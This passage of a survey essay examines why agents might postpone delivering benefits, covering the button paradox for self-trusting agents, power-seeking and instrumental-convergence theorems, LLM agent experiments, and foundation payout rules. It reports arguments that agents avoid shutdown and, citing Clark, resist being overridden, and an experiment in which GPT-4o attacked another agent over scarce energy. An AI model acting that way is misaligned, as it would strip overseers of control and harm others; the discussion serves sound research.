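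It is therefore consistent for every agent to be certain that someone will press while nobody does. It is also consistent for every agent to press, so the rules allow success but don't ensure it. This false certainty is possible because each probability only has to be consistent with the agent's own action and the next probability. If agent 1's successors never press, p₁ is 1 because p₂ is 1, p₂ is 1 because p₃ is 1, and so on forever.

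The false certainty disappears if there is a last agent. With 100 agents, p₁₀₁ is 0 because nobody is left to press, so agent 100 has to press, and the other 99 are right to be certain that someone will.

### An argument with no starting point

Critics of the paradox have compared the button argument to a recursive definition without a base case. A program can compute the factorial of 5 by multiplying 5 by the factorial of 4, which is 4 times the factorial of 3, and so on, but the calculation has to stop somewhere. In the button argument, each agent relies on the next to press the button, and none ever does. These critics conclude that the argument is circular and poses no puzzle.

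This diagnosis is correct, and it suggests a remedy. A designer can add a countdown to the chain, giving each successor a smaller number and requiring the agent that reaches zero to press the button. The countdown's length doesn't have to be fixed at the start. Soares mentions a stronger version of parametric polymorphism that can express goals such as doing something eventually, while letting the agent wait for some time before it must choose a deadline. This version uses ordinals, an extension of the counting numbers in which every countdown still ends after finitely many steps.

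But the objection does not solve the problem. Within Marcello's Waterfall, each agent's inference is valid, given what its system proves about the next system. The fault is in the chain as a whole, and no single agent will find it, so the designer has to prevent it. Someone also has to choose the length of the countdown, and if the benefit grows while it runs, this is as hard as choosing a delivery date for the growing fund.

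### Finite worlds

It is also hard to see how agents could put off pressing the button forever in a world that lasts for a finite time. If they know which step is the last, the final agent presses the button and the paradox disappears. Researchers who defend the problem treat it mainly as a test of reasoning. A person sees at once that someone must press the button, so a theory that lets every agent leave it unpressed fails to capture something about good reasoning, and designers should not rely on that theory elsewhere.

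A finite world can still produce a bad result, because agents may not know when it will end. Suppose the world ends after step 1,000, but every agent assumes that it will have a successor. The agent at step 1,000 then leaves the button for a successor that will never exist. It could avoid this only by taking into account the risk that the world will end.

### Continuous goals

*Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* concedes that its construction is vulnerable to the paradox, but does not consider this a severe problem. It takes this to mean only that the goal must satisfy a form of the continuity condition: whenever a history fails to achieve the goal, some finite opening part of it must already guarantee the failure. "Someone presses by step 100" meets this condition, but "someone presses eventually" does not.

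Discounting shows why such conditions work. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a press by 0.99. If nobody presses, the value an agent places on its own position has to be 0.99 times the value its successor places on the next one. If an agent values its position at 0.5, its successor has to value the next one at about 0.505, and after 69 steps the value would have to exceed 1, more than any press is worth. The only consistent value without a press is zero, and an agent that expects zero from waiting presses immediately.

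Some people would hesitate to accept full continuity, because it implies that a flourishing civilization that lasted for a long enough finite time and then died out would be almost as good as one that lasted forever. The weaker condition does not imply this, because it rules out only sudden drops in value, not sudden rises. It allows an agent to care a great deal about a civilization never ending, since an end at any date is visible at that date, but it rules out the goal that somebody presses a button at some unspecified time.

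### A chance that the successor fails

If there is a 1% chance that the button breaks before the next step, leaving it is worth at most 0.99 and pressing it is worth 1, so the agent should press. Any such risk, however small, solves the original problem, but only if the failure is permanent. If each successor instead forgets half the time and presses otherwise, the chance that ten in a row forget is below 0.1%, and over an endless series someone is almost certain to press.

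A small risk of failure is less effective at stopping an agent from waiting when the benefit grows. If the benefit rises by 5% a step, waiting one step is worth 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, times as much as delivering now, as long as the successor delivers. The agent still prefers to wait, and because it trusts its successor, it still doesn't see that the successor will wait too. The agent also has to include the risk in its calculation. An agent that treats a proof about its successor as certain ignores the possibility of failure, and the agents with the reflective oracle assign a probability of exactly 1 to a press that never happens.

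### Trust between agents that maximize expected utility

The more recent *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) does not base trust on proofs. It defines one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. The paper builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, which take the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face.

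In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a whole plan at once. Demski and colleagues assume that only the agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does. For any plan that includes self-modification, an equally good plan without it produces the same behaviour, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the button problem, this agent would see that never pressing is worth 0 and choose a plan that includes a press. With the growing fund and no discounting, it would have no best plan.

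Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation determines every decision, so the agent never has to trust a later self. They therefore also study a version that makes one decision at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to choose red, it chooses red too, because a mixture earns nothing.

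For this version, they prove that, under several assumptions, the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. They consider one of these assumptions rather strong because it requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also restrict each self-modification to a single later decision.

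These theorems concern whether an agent wants to change its later choices, and it may not want to even if those choices never deliver. Suppose an agent that decides one step at a time starts out certain that a later self will press Yudkowsky's button. It then estimates that pressing the button now and leaving it for later are both worth 1, so it may leave the button at every step. It also has no reason to modify its later selves, because it expects them to succeed. Replacing proofs with expected utility removes the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but the paradox can remain if the agent's beliefs about its successors are wrong.

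Such an agent would also find it hard to learn that it was wrong. Demski and colleagues expect that realistic theorems will still have to limit self-modification, because an agent cannot observe in finite time how an endless chain of modifications turns out. The unsigned *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to relax their strongest assumption by allowing the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by a small amount, and argues that this error shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns from its rewards. But if the button has no deadline, an agent that keeps putting off pressing it receives no reward and sees no failure at any step, so it has nothing to learn from.

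## Whether the usefulness of resources leads to endless accumulation

Unlike the agents in the button problem, which wait even though waiting gains them nothing, an agent that gathers resources usually gains something, because resources help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems of almost any design would therefore try to acquire resources, and would also protect themselves and their goals. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes his description of these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals, because these make success more likely for a wide range of final goals. His examples are self-preservation,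 keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Even if more resources always help, it does not follow that an agent will never stop gathering them. It is one claim that resources are useful for most goals, another that agents will therefore gather them, and a third that agents will keep gathering them instead of using them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that even the step from usefulness to gathering needs an argument. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

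The usefulness of resources gives an agent a reason to gather them, but doesn't by itself imply that it will gather them endlessly. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that gathers as much matter as it can, is a danger to everyone else, but it doesn't hoard, because it turns the matter into paperclips. An optimal saver can also use every extra unit of capital, yet with a 5% return, a utility curvature of 2 and no discounting, it still delivers 2.5% of its fund each year. Whether an agent keeps gathering depends on how much more it gains by using resources later than by using them now.

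### A model of an agent that gathers resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The world consists of several regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions require resources, and some produce new ones. A plan is a finite series of actions that ends with the action HALT in every region. The agent picks a plan with the highest total value, summed over the final states of the regions.

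An agent might still act in a region it is indifferent to, meaning that it values all of the region's states equally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain why using what they call a cheap lunch, a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources the agent puts in and at some point produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later return it. Their formal definition is stricter than this example, because it does not allow resources to fall even temporarily. A cheap lunch that needs no resources at all is a free lunch.

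The lemma starts with any plan that gathers nothing from the region. If a cheap lunch needs only resources that this plan leaves idle, the agent can add the lunch to the plan without changing its utility. The lunch returns all the resources it uses, so the agent always has at least as many resources as before and can still take all the same actions elsewhere. Every other region therefore ends in the same state, and the agent doesn't care how this one ends.

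The lemma therefore proves only that gathering does no harm. If leaving the region alone is optimal, taking resources from it is optimal too. The agent has a positive reason to gather only if the resources allow some plan that beats the best plan without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then takes something from the region. The same is true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there. In each of these results, the agent has a reason to want the resources only if it does something with them before it halts.

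### Why this agent stops gathering

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants the regions it cares about to contain as many 1s as possible at the end. Suppose it cares about a region that contains four 0s and is indifferent to another region of four bits. It burns the four bits in the second region and uses the energy to turn all four 0s in the first into 1s. If it kept the energy instead, its utility would be zero.

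Anyone living in the burned region suffers, which worries Benson-Tilsen and Soares, but the agent has used everything it took. Their assumptions guarantee this kind of ending. The agent's utility depends on the states of the regions, with no credit for leftover resources, and every plan has to halt. There are only finitely many possible final states, so one of them must be the best the agent can reach, and the agent can reach it in a finite number of steps. They made all sets finite to avoid the complications of infinitely many strategies, and the growing fund is one of those complications.

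These assumptions do not guarantee early delivery. Only the final state counts, so the agent gains nothing by setting a bit to 1 early. In the Bit Universe, an agent that idles for a million steps before spending its energy does as well as one that spends it immediately.

Endless accumulation becomes possible if resources can grow without limit. Suppose the agent starts with one unit of energy, unspent energy doubles at every step, and the supply of 0s is endless. The agent can set 1,024 bits if it spends its energy after 10 steps, and 2,048 if it waits one more step. Every permitted plan still ends with a halt, but halting later is always better, so the agent has no best plan, as with the growing fund.

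Changing the agent's utility function could cause hoarding even in the finite model. If the agent valued a stored unit of energy more than a bit set to 1, it would burn the bits and keep the energy. But it would then want energy for its own sake, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about agents that want resources as a means to other goals.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that move among a finite number of states, collect the current state's reward at every step, and discount later rewards geometrically by a factor γ. The paper defines a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged across many possible reward functions.

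Suppose an agent can either shut down forever or enter a room where it can stay in one of two places. Shutdown and each of the two places have a random reward between 0 and 1. Shutting down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Being in the room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, because the agent can choose where to stay.

Turner and colleagues study which behaviour is optimal for most goals by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them to shutdown and the two places in the room. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six. In the other four, one of the places in the room does, so an agent that maximizes its average reward prefers the room. Their theorems extend this reasoning to larger environments and show that, in many of these environments, most reward functions make it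 optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

From these results they conjectured, without proof, that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They noted a precedent in turnpike theory, a part of economics that studies how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal.

The agents that Turner and colleagues study keep options open so that they can use them later. In their example, the agent enters a room because it prefers one of the two places it can reach from there, then goes to that place and stays. Turner and colleagues also warn that some of their theorems describe where agents end up but not how they get there. They give an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

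A simple case shows how the conjecture would affect when the agent delivers. Suppose a stock starts at 1 and grows by 1 for every step that the agent waits. Once the agent stops at size k, the principal receives k at every later step. For an agent with discount factor γ, waiting another step is worthwhile while k is below γ/(1 − γ). The agent therefore lets the stock grow to about 10 if γ is 0.9, about 100 if it is 0.99 and about 1,000 if it is 0.999. If the stock cannot exceed 500, the agent with a γ of 0.999 stops at 500, and so does an agent that maximizes its average reward.

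A discount factor closer to 1 therefore leads to longer accumulation, but in Turner and colleagues' setting the accumulation always ends. With finitely many states, every reward function has an optimal policy. They also consider only policies that choose each action from the present state alone, so an agent cannot idle in one state for a million steps and then move on. In a world without chance, such an agent settles into a repeating pattern within as many steps as there are states. This guarantee is weak because a realistic description of the world would have an enormous number of states.

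Turner and Tadepalli later extended the theorems, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), to many decision procedures that need not find the best option. An agent without a best plan might well use such a procedure. But like the original theorems, the extension is about which outcomes agents tend to choose, and it does not establish a time by which they will use the resources they have gathered.

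### A strong tendency to wait, followed by delivery

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much one can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. In his model, an agent makes a finite number of choices and reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent has more power in a position from which it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney gives it a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance.

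Tarsney proves that if one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If a position widens the range of options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept a small risk to get there. He suggests that acquiring money, energy or computing power might have this effect, though he admits that this idealizes real resources.

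Waiting, like most real choices, closes off some possibilities, since an agent that waits can no longer deliver today. Suppose an agent can deliver in any one of 99 years or never, and each of these 100 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. In the first year, delivering leads to one outcome and waiting leaves the other 99 open, so there is a 99% chance that the agent waits. But there is only a 1% chance that "never" is its favourite, so there is also a 99% chance that it eventually delivers. The agent with the growing fund behaves differently because it prefers every later delivery to every earlier one, whereas this agent's preferences are random.

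Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes good mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes bad wants a better chance of the few good ones. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't always predict which position it will prefer.

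Tarsney argues that predictions about an agent are easier if it has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Most agents would find this attractive and might take large risks to get it. But such power has a limit when the number of outcomes is finite. Once an agent can bring about any outcome it likes, it has no further use for gathering resources, and its goals determine when it delivers. If the possible deliveries grow without end, no amount of power is enough to reach the best one.

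### Objections to the predictions about behaviour

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems are about avoiding shutdown, while their remark about accumulating resources is a conjecture with little argument behind it. He also describes an environment he calls Dreamland, in which a large network of connected states replaces shutdown. An agent that enters can move around freely but never leave, and it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, so we could keep agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see that all these states are much alike, then we can learn little from counting states about whether it would avoid shutdown either.

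Dreamland also shows why the number of options an agent has is a poor guide to whether it delivers benefits. An agent there always has many options, but nobody outside Dreamland benefits from any of them.

Thorstad's last objection is that counting the ways to shuffle rewards doesn't show how likely an agent is to have the resulting values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a different set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to shuffle the numbers, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. An agent's values depend on how it learned them, and Turner and colleagues' model leaves out that learning process.

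This is a good objection to predictions based on counting goals, but the argument for keeping the fund invested starts from one particular goal, getting as much as possible to the principal, which designers might choose on purpose. The values that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank would not stop this agent from leaving the money invested for another year, because doing so breaks no law and takes nothing from anyone else. The agent needs a reason to care about when the principal benefits in order to deliver.

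The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also doubts that convergence is strong. Clark reports that Gallow finds random desires produce only biases towards certain choices. Agents lean towards preserving their desires and keeping more choices open for later, but not towards their own survival. Drawing on the same work, Thorstad adds that a bias towards preserving options is not a bias towards making them as secure as possible.

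The size of a bias toward waiting in a single choice does not determine how many agents never deliver, because that depends on what the agents want. Gallow's biases describe how choices vary between agents with different desires. If 60% of possible agents prefer to wait this year, many of the same agents may prefer to wait next year for the same reason. By contrast, if an agent had a 60% chance of waiting each year, independently of other years, its chance of waiting 20 years in a row would be below 0.01%.

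Clark's argument suggests that a principal might find it hard to correct an agent that waits. An agent that regards its goal as settled has an incentive to make overrides less likely, because anyone who can override it reduces its chance of success. Clark argues that a benevolent goal does not remove this incentive, because the agent can influence those people without harming anyone. By this reasoning, an agent that plans to deliver benefits in year 500 would treat a request for them in year 3 as a threat to its plan. The argument does not apply to an agent that is unsure of its goal, which may prefer to let people correct it.

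### Experiments with resource-gathering agents

Thorstad describes a 2022 experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In environments with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The agent had apparently come to value the keys themselves, so it was not gathering them only for their usefulness. Thorstad doubts that a modern language model would make this mistake. When he asked GPT-4o about the strategy, it replied that hoarding keys without using them would be counterproductive.

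A model that gives the right answer to a question may still behave differently over a long run. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model completed 10 trials of 100 steps on each of four simple tasks. At each step, the model received the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, and replied with one or two numbers.

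The sustainability task is the closest to managing a fund. The model harvests from a stock that regrows, up to a limit of 20. After each harvest, the new stock is the remaining amount plus one, raised to the power of 1.1. When the stock is at 20, the model can take 5 units at every step indefinitely, because the remaining 15 grow back to 20.

At step 34 of one logged run, when the stock was about 12, GPT-4o mini began a repeating cycle of harvesting 2, 3 and then 4 units. It continued this cycle after the stock reached its limit, and the run ended with a full stock. Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the model was copying its own earlier actions. That fits the log better than hoarding does, because the cycle began before the stock was full, and an agent saving for a larger harvest would have taken more once the stock could no longer grow. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, harvested so much that it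 slowed the regrowth.

The other tasks produced more extreme behaviour. In one, the model had to keep two quantities near a target of 100. Each unit it consumed earned 1 point, but once a quantity was more than 10 units above the target, each unit of excess lost the model 10 points. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption of the second quantity by 5 units at almost every turn, reaching 325 by step 99. It finished 10,978 units above the target. This was runaway growth, but the model was not saving anything for later.

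In another task, the model divided 10 units per step between two totals, with diminishing returns to each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 on and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. Under the task's formula, this earned about 254 points from harvesting, whereas an even split would have earned about 337. The uneven totals also brought heavy penalties. In most runs, the models succeeded at the remaining task, keeping a single quantity near its target.

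These failures usually followed a period of sensible behaviour, and some runs had none. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models that went wrong usually did not recover, and that a hint about balancing the two totals helped but did not prevent every failure. The runs described here come from excerpts that Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose to illustrate failures. They published the full logs of all runs but no overall scores, so these examples do not show how common each failure was. Newer models may behave differently.

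In other simulations, language-model agents have more often used resources too early. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) tested groups of agents that shared a stock of fish for 12 months. The groups that failed typically took more than 70% of the fish in the first harvest and lost the stock within a month or two. Groups that began by taking less than half kept fishing for the whole year.

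*Theory of Scene* (2026) extended a similar fishery to 120 rounds and compared methods of coordinating the agents. With the best method, the agents harvested about half the stock in each ordinary round, which the fish could replace, and took nearly everything at the end. Waiting until then to use up the stock was best because the last round was fixed and known. With two other methods, the stock collapsed earlier. The successful agents delivered benefits throughout, whereas an optimal saver with low curvature delivers very little until near the end.

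Agents may also invest too little. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market in which agents either train or bid for work. Agents that look only one period ahead bid too often and train too little. The business simulation *CEO-Bench* (2026) requires large investments that pay off much later. Its designers consider this a harder test of planning than running a vending machine, where successes accumulate steadily.

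*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) looked at gathering under extreme scarcity. When two agents were running out of energy, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the instructions presented the situation as a game. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in most trials. The result is evidence about gathering rather than endless accumulation, because GPT-4o immediately needed the energy it took to survive.

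None of these experiments closely resembles the growing fund. The stock in BioBlue stopped growing at 20, and the agents in the long fishery game knew when it would end. To test whether a language-model agent would keep postponing delivery, researchers would need to give it a resource that keeps growing and a principal who benefits only when the agent pays out, with no set end date.

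## Human trustees and managers who hold wealth for others

Many charitable foundations already work under almost these conditions. Their assets keep growing, they have no end date, and the people they exist to help gain nothing until the foundations pay out. Company managers also decide each year how much of other people's money to keep and reinvest. The behaviour of both groups is evidence of how agents act when waiting yields more.

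### The philanthropist's paradox

Suppose a donor wants to do as much good as possible and values a benefit equally whenever it comes. The donor's money grows by 7% a year, while the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 5%. Giving next year then does about 2% more good than giving now. The same is true every year, so the donor never gives and does no good. This problem, called the philanthropist's paradox, has the same structure as the growing fund, except that the gain from waiting is the gap between two growth rates. If the cost of doing good rises faster than the money grows, the donor should give everything immediately.

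*RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell 2018) gives an economist's reason to expect the gap to last. (RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference", the pure discount rate.) Suppose investors are indifferent between a dollar now and $1.07 next year. If they cared as much about their welfare next year as now, a unit of welfare would have to cost 7% more next year. But most people are impatient. If they discount next year's welfare by 2%, its cost rises by only about 5%, and a patient donor can do 2% more good by waiting. Trammell told a reader that the argument's weakest point is that what looks like impatience may be uncertainty about later payoffs.

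The cost of helping particular people can rise faster than 5% for a time. In an example from Bouchard's *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025), $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives now, at $5,500 a life. If the poorest countries are as rich in 100 years as the United States is today, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million. The $10 billion would have grown to $8.68 trillion by then, enough to save about 1.16 million lives.

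In this example, the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year for a century. Trammell argues that such a rise has to end, because a donor can always give the money to ordinary investors to spend instead, and the cost of helping them rises by only 5% a year. If the cost of saving a life also rose by 5% a year after the first century, a donor who waited about 24 years more would again do better than one who gave now. Bouchard's figures therefore support giving now over giving in 100 years, but not over giving at every later date.

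Trammell accepts that his argument seems to imply investing forever and never giving. He answers that investment returns will eventually stop outpacing the rising cost of doing good. Someone may seize the fund, investors may become so rich that good projects run out, or the world may be about to end. He concludes that if only the end of the world would stop returns from outpacing that cost, the donor should invest until the last day and then give everything away.

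The paradox can also arise from a moving horizon. Suppose a donor counts only people alive at the time of each decision. In 2027 the best plan might be to invest for 40 years and give in 2067, when many of those people will still be alive. By 2067 a new generation counts as well, and the same calculation favours waiting until 2107. If the donor had made the first plan binding, at least some of the people alive in 2027 would have benefited.

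Some donors specify in the terms of a gift when the recipient can stop investing the money and start spending it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *An oil tycoon places unusual conditions on 100 million donation* describes two $50 million gifts from the foundation of T. Boone Pickens to medical institutions in Texas. Neither institution could spend its money until the account reached $500 million, and each had 25 years to reach that amount. Through investment alone, meeting the deadline would require a return of almost 10% a year, and a 5% return would take 47 years, but the agreements let the institutions raise money elsewhere.

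### When a patient fund should spend

Trammell made a fuller case for patience in an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...*. He argued that donors who wait not only earn a return but can also learn how to give better. A donor two hundred years ago, for example, could not have known that bed nets prevent malaria. He also argued that a better time to give may come, because if the future is long, the present is unlikely to be when money can do the most good.

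He used land to show how little it costs to buy something in the distant future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright, so someone who buys land and leases it out for a century pays only about 10% of the price for the use of it after the lease ends.

Trammell suggested a rule for how much such a fund should spend in ordinary times, assuming that the good done rises with the logarithm of yearly spending. Under this rule, the fund should spend a share of its money each year equal to its yearly risk of failure, including extinction, seizure of the money and trustees abandoning the original purpose. If these risks add up to 1% a year, it should spend 1%.

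The optimal-saving formula gives the same answer for a curvature of 1 if the hazard rate replaces the discount rate, but the result is sensitive to both the risk and the curvature. At a curvature of 1 with no risk, the share to spend falls to zero and there is no best plan. With a 1% risk and a 5% return, raising the curvature from 1 to 2 raises the share the fund should spend each year from 1% to 3%. Trammell saw about a one-in-three chance that within five years he would think he should have recommended saving less.

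The advice also depends on what other donors do. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studies funders who pay for the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing later.

To see why, suppose that the value of each year's total spending rises with its logarithm. An impatient funder always pays out 2.5% of its fund each year, while a patient funder thinks that 0.5% of their combined money would be right. If each starts with 100, the impatient funder spends 2.5 in the first year, but the patient funder wants total spending of only 1. So the patient funder invests everything until its fund is four times as large as the other. If both earn the same return, this takes about 55 years, or about 240 years if the patient funder starts with 1 instead of 100.

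Trammell (2020) concludes in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that, under standard assumptions, patient donors should in most circumstances invest most of their resources. Trammell also finds that patience typically makes the largest relative difference to the smallest funds.

A patient fund could also spend early if it found an unusually good opportunity, but an emergency is not necessarily one. When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that the pandemic was probably not a reason for patient donors to spend more. He expected most of the damage to occur within a few years, and governments and impatient donors were willing to fund the response to such a crisis. A fund that reasons this way leaves most urgent needs to others, so for decades an outsider could not tell it apart from one that will never pay out.

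### Who should do the saving

Bouchard also objects to patient giving for the recipients' sake. If a foundation invests $10 billion at 7% for 100 years, it will have about $8.68 trillion to give to poor people. But if it gives them the $10 billion now and they invest it at 7% for 100 years, they and their heirs will have the same amount, because the growth does not depend on who owns the investments. The recipients could copy any plan the foundation might carry out for them, or choose a different one, such as spending part of the money on food, medicine or school fees.

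Bouchard argues that if very poor people would spend the money rather than invest it, spending it is probably better for them, and asks whether they would want a foundation to take half their income and invest it for twenty years.

Trammell's reasoning suggests a different reply. People discount their own future welfare and care less about their descendants than about themselves, so a donor who counts everyone equally could do more good over the generations by being more patient than the recipients. The disagreement is therefore about whom the agent serves. A donor spending their own money may put future people first, but a pension trustee has much less freedom and could hardly withhold pensions because the members' grandchildren would gain more from the money.

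Bouchard's comparison implies that an agent serving particular people should invest on a principal's behalf only if it earns more than the principal could, or if the principal cannot save, as with young children and people who have no safe place to keep money. The principal's return includes whatever they gain by repaying debt, buying tools or treating an illness. Suppose the agent earns 7%, so that 100 becomes 387 in 20 years. A principal who can also earn 7% loses nothing by receiving the 100 now, and can choose how to use it. A principal whose only option is a savings account at 1% would have 122 after 20 years, so the agent can add something by investing. A principal who owes money at 15% is better off receiving the 100 now, because repaying 100 of the debt avoids owing 1,637 after 20 years.

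The test determines who should hold the money, but not when to stop investing it. An agent that always earns more than its principal would pass the test every year and could still keep investing forever. It can avoid this by letting the principal withdraw money at any time, so that the principal benefits from the agent's higher return and remains free to choose when to use the money.

There are two important exceptions. The first is people who are not yet born, who cannot receive money now and whose ancestors may not save enough for them. The second is public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. If a town shares out its flood-defence fund among 1,000 residents, each resident who saves towards a barrier bears the whole cost and gets about a thousandth of the benefit. Few will save, so it can be better for an agent to hold the money, even if the agent earns no more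 on it than the residents would.

The exception for future people needs a limit, because there are always people yet to be born. Without one, a fund could keep saving for the next generation and never have to pay anyone. The fund can pay each generation once it is alive, and from then on the test applies to that generation's share of the money.

### Managers who keep the cash

The economist Michael Jensen described a similar conflict between managers and shareholders in his 1986 article *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*. He defined free cash flow as the cash left over once a company has funded every project that earns more than its cost of capital, which is roughly what its shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Shareholders would do better to receive this cash, but managers tend to keep it because running a larger company brings them more power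 and usually more pay. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, where companies with plenty of cash kept exploring for oil even though the returns were poor.

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year and has good projects for $40 million of it. Its shareholders can earn 10% elsewhere. If the managers put the other $60 million into projects that earn 4% a year indefinitely, the company gains $2.4 million a year. At 10%, that income is worth $24 million, so the shareholders lose $36 million. The managers have failed the test above because the shareholders could have earned more by investing the money themselves.

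Managers can promise higher dividends and later cut them. Jensen argued that debt makes a promise to pay out cash credible. If the company borrows $500 million at 10% and hands the money to its shareholders, it owes $50 million in interest every year, which leaves only $10 million of the free cash. If it fails to pay, the lenders can force it into bankruptcy in court. Jensen recognised that debt also has costs, and that his argument applies mainly to companies with a lot of cash and few good projects. A young company with many good projects might have to give some of them up to pay the interest.

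The managers Jensen describes benefit personally from growth, unlike the agent with the growing fund, which wants only to benefit its principal. But a debt forces both to pay out money, because the payment falls due whatever their reasons for waiting.

### The 5% rule for foundations

A foundation has no shareholders to demand its cash and usually no large debts. Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, applies Jensen's argument to American foundations, treating the donor as the principal. Foundation managers have steady jobs that depend on the foundation's survival, and Galle cites a survey in which they favoured accumulation because they could see the assets grow. The tax system also encourages delay. A donor who gives $10 million in shares can save up to $7.7 million in tax, including estate tax otherwise due at death, and the foundation's investments then grow almost untaxed.

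US law requires private foundations to spend a minimum share of their assets on grants and other charitable purposes. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Despite gains in assets many funds stick to the legal minimum*, Congress introduced the requirement in 1969 because it worried that too many foundations were sitting on their wealth, and in 1981 it set the minimum at 5% of net investment assets. Foundations calculate this amount each year and must spend it by the end of the following year or pay a heavy penalty.

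The rule has gaps. Some administrative costs count towards the 5%, including reasonable pay for members of the donor's family, though Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns* notes that the cost of overseeing investments does not. Universities usually face no minimum, and neither do donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which donors recommend grants over time. Galle reports that about a fifth of the organisations that run these accounts had an average payout of zero over the period covered by tax data. A foundation can meet its minimum by moving money into one of these accounts.

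In the Chronicle's survey of the wealthiest foundations, 57 out of 88 aimed to spend no more than the law required. *Foundation giving is up* (Sato, 2026) gives more recent figures, the 2025 payout rates of 288 independent foundations, from a survey by Candid, an organisation that collects data on charities.

| Payout rate in 2025 | Number of foundations |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 30 |
| 5% to 5.4% | 142 |
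| 5.5% to 6.9% | 50 |
| 7% to 9.9% | 33 |
| 10% or more | 33 |

Almost half of the foundations paid out within half a percentage point above the legal minimum, and the median rate has been 5% for five years. One foundation said it "sort of backed into" its rate by calculating what the law required, rather than choosing it strategically. In early 2025 the MacArthur Foundation promised to pay out at least 6% for two years and urged others to follow, but the median did not change. Sato concludes that the minimum in effect works as a maximum. That is too strong for the whole group, since 40% of these foundations paid 5.5% or more. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only 8% of the foundations that Candid approached replied to the wider survey.

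Family foundations seem to be moving away from spending only the required minimum. NCFP's *More Family Foundations are Paying More than Five Percent Annually. Here’s Why* reports that 25% of them spend just the minimum, down from 38% in 2015. Large foundations may differ. Flannery's *The 5 Percent Foundation Payout Requirement May Be a Floor* (2023) finds that most private foundations stay close to 5% and that the largest are unlikely to give much more.

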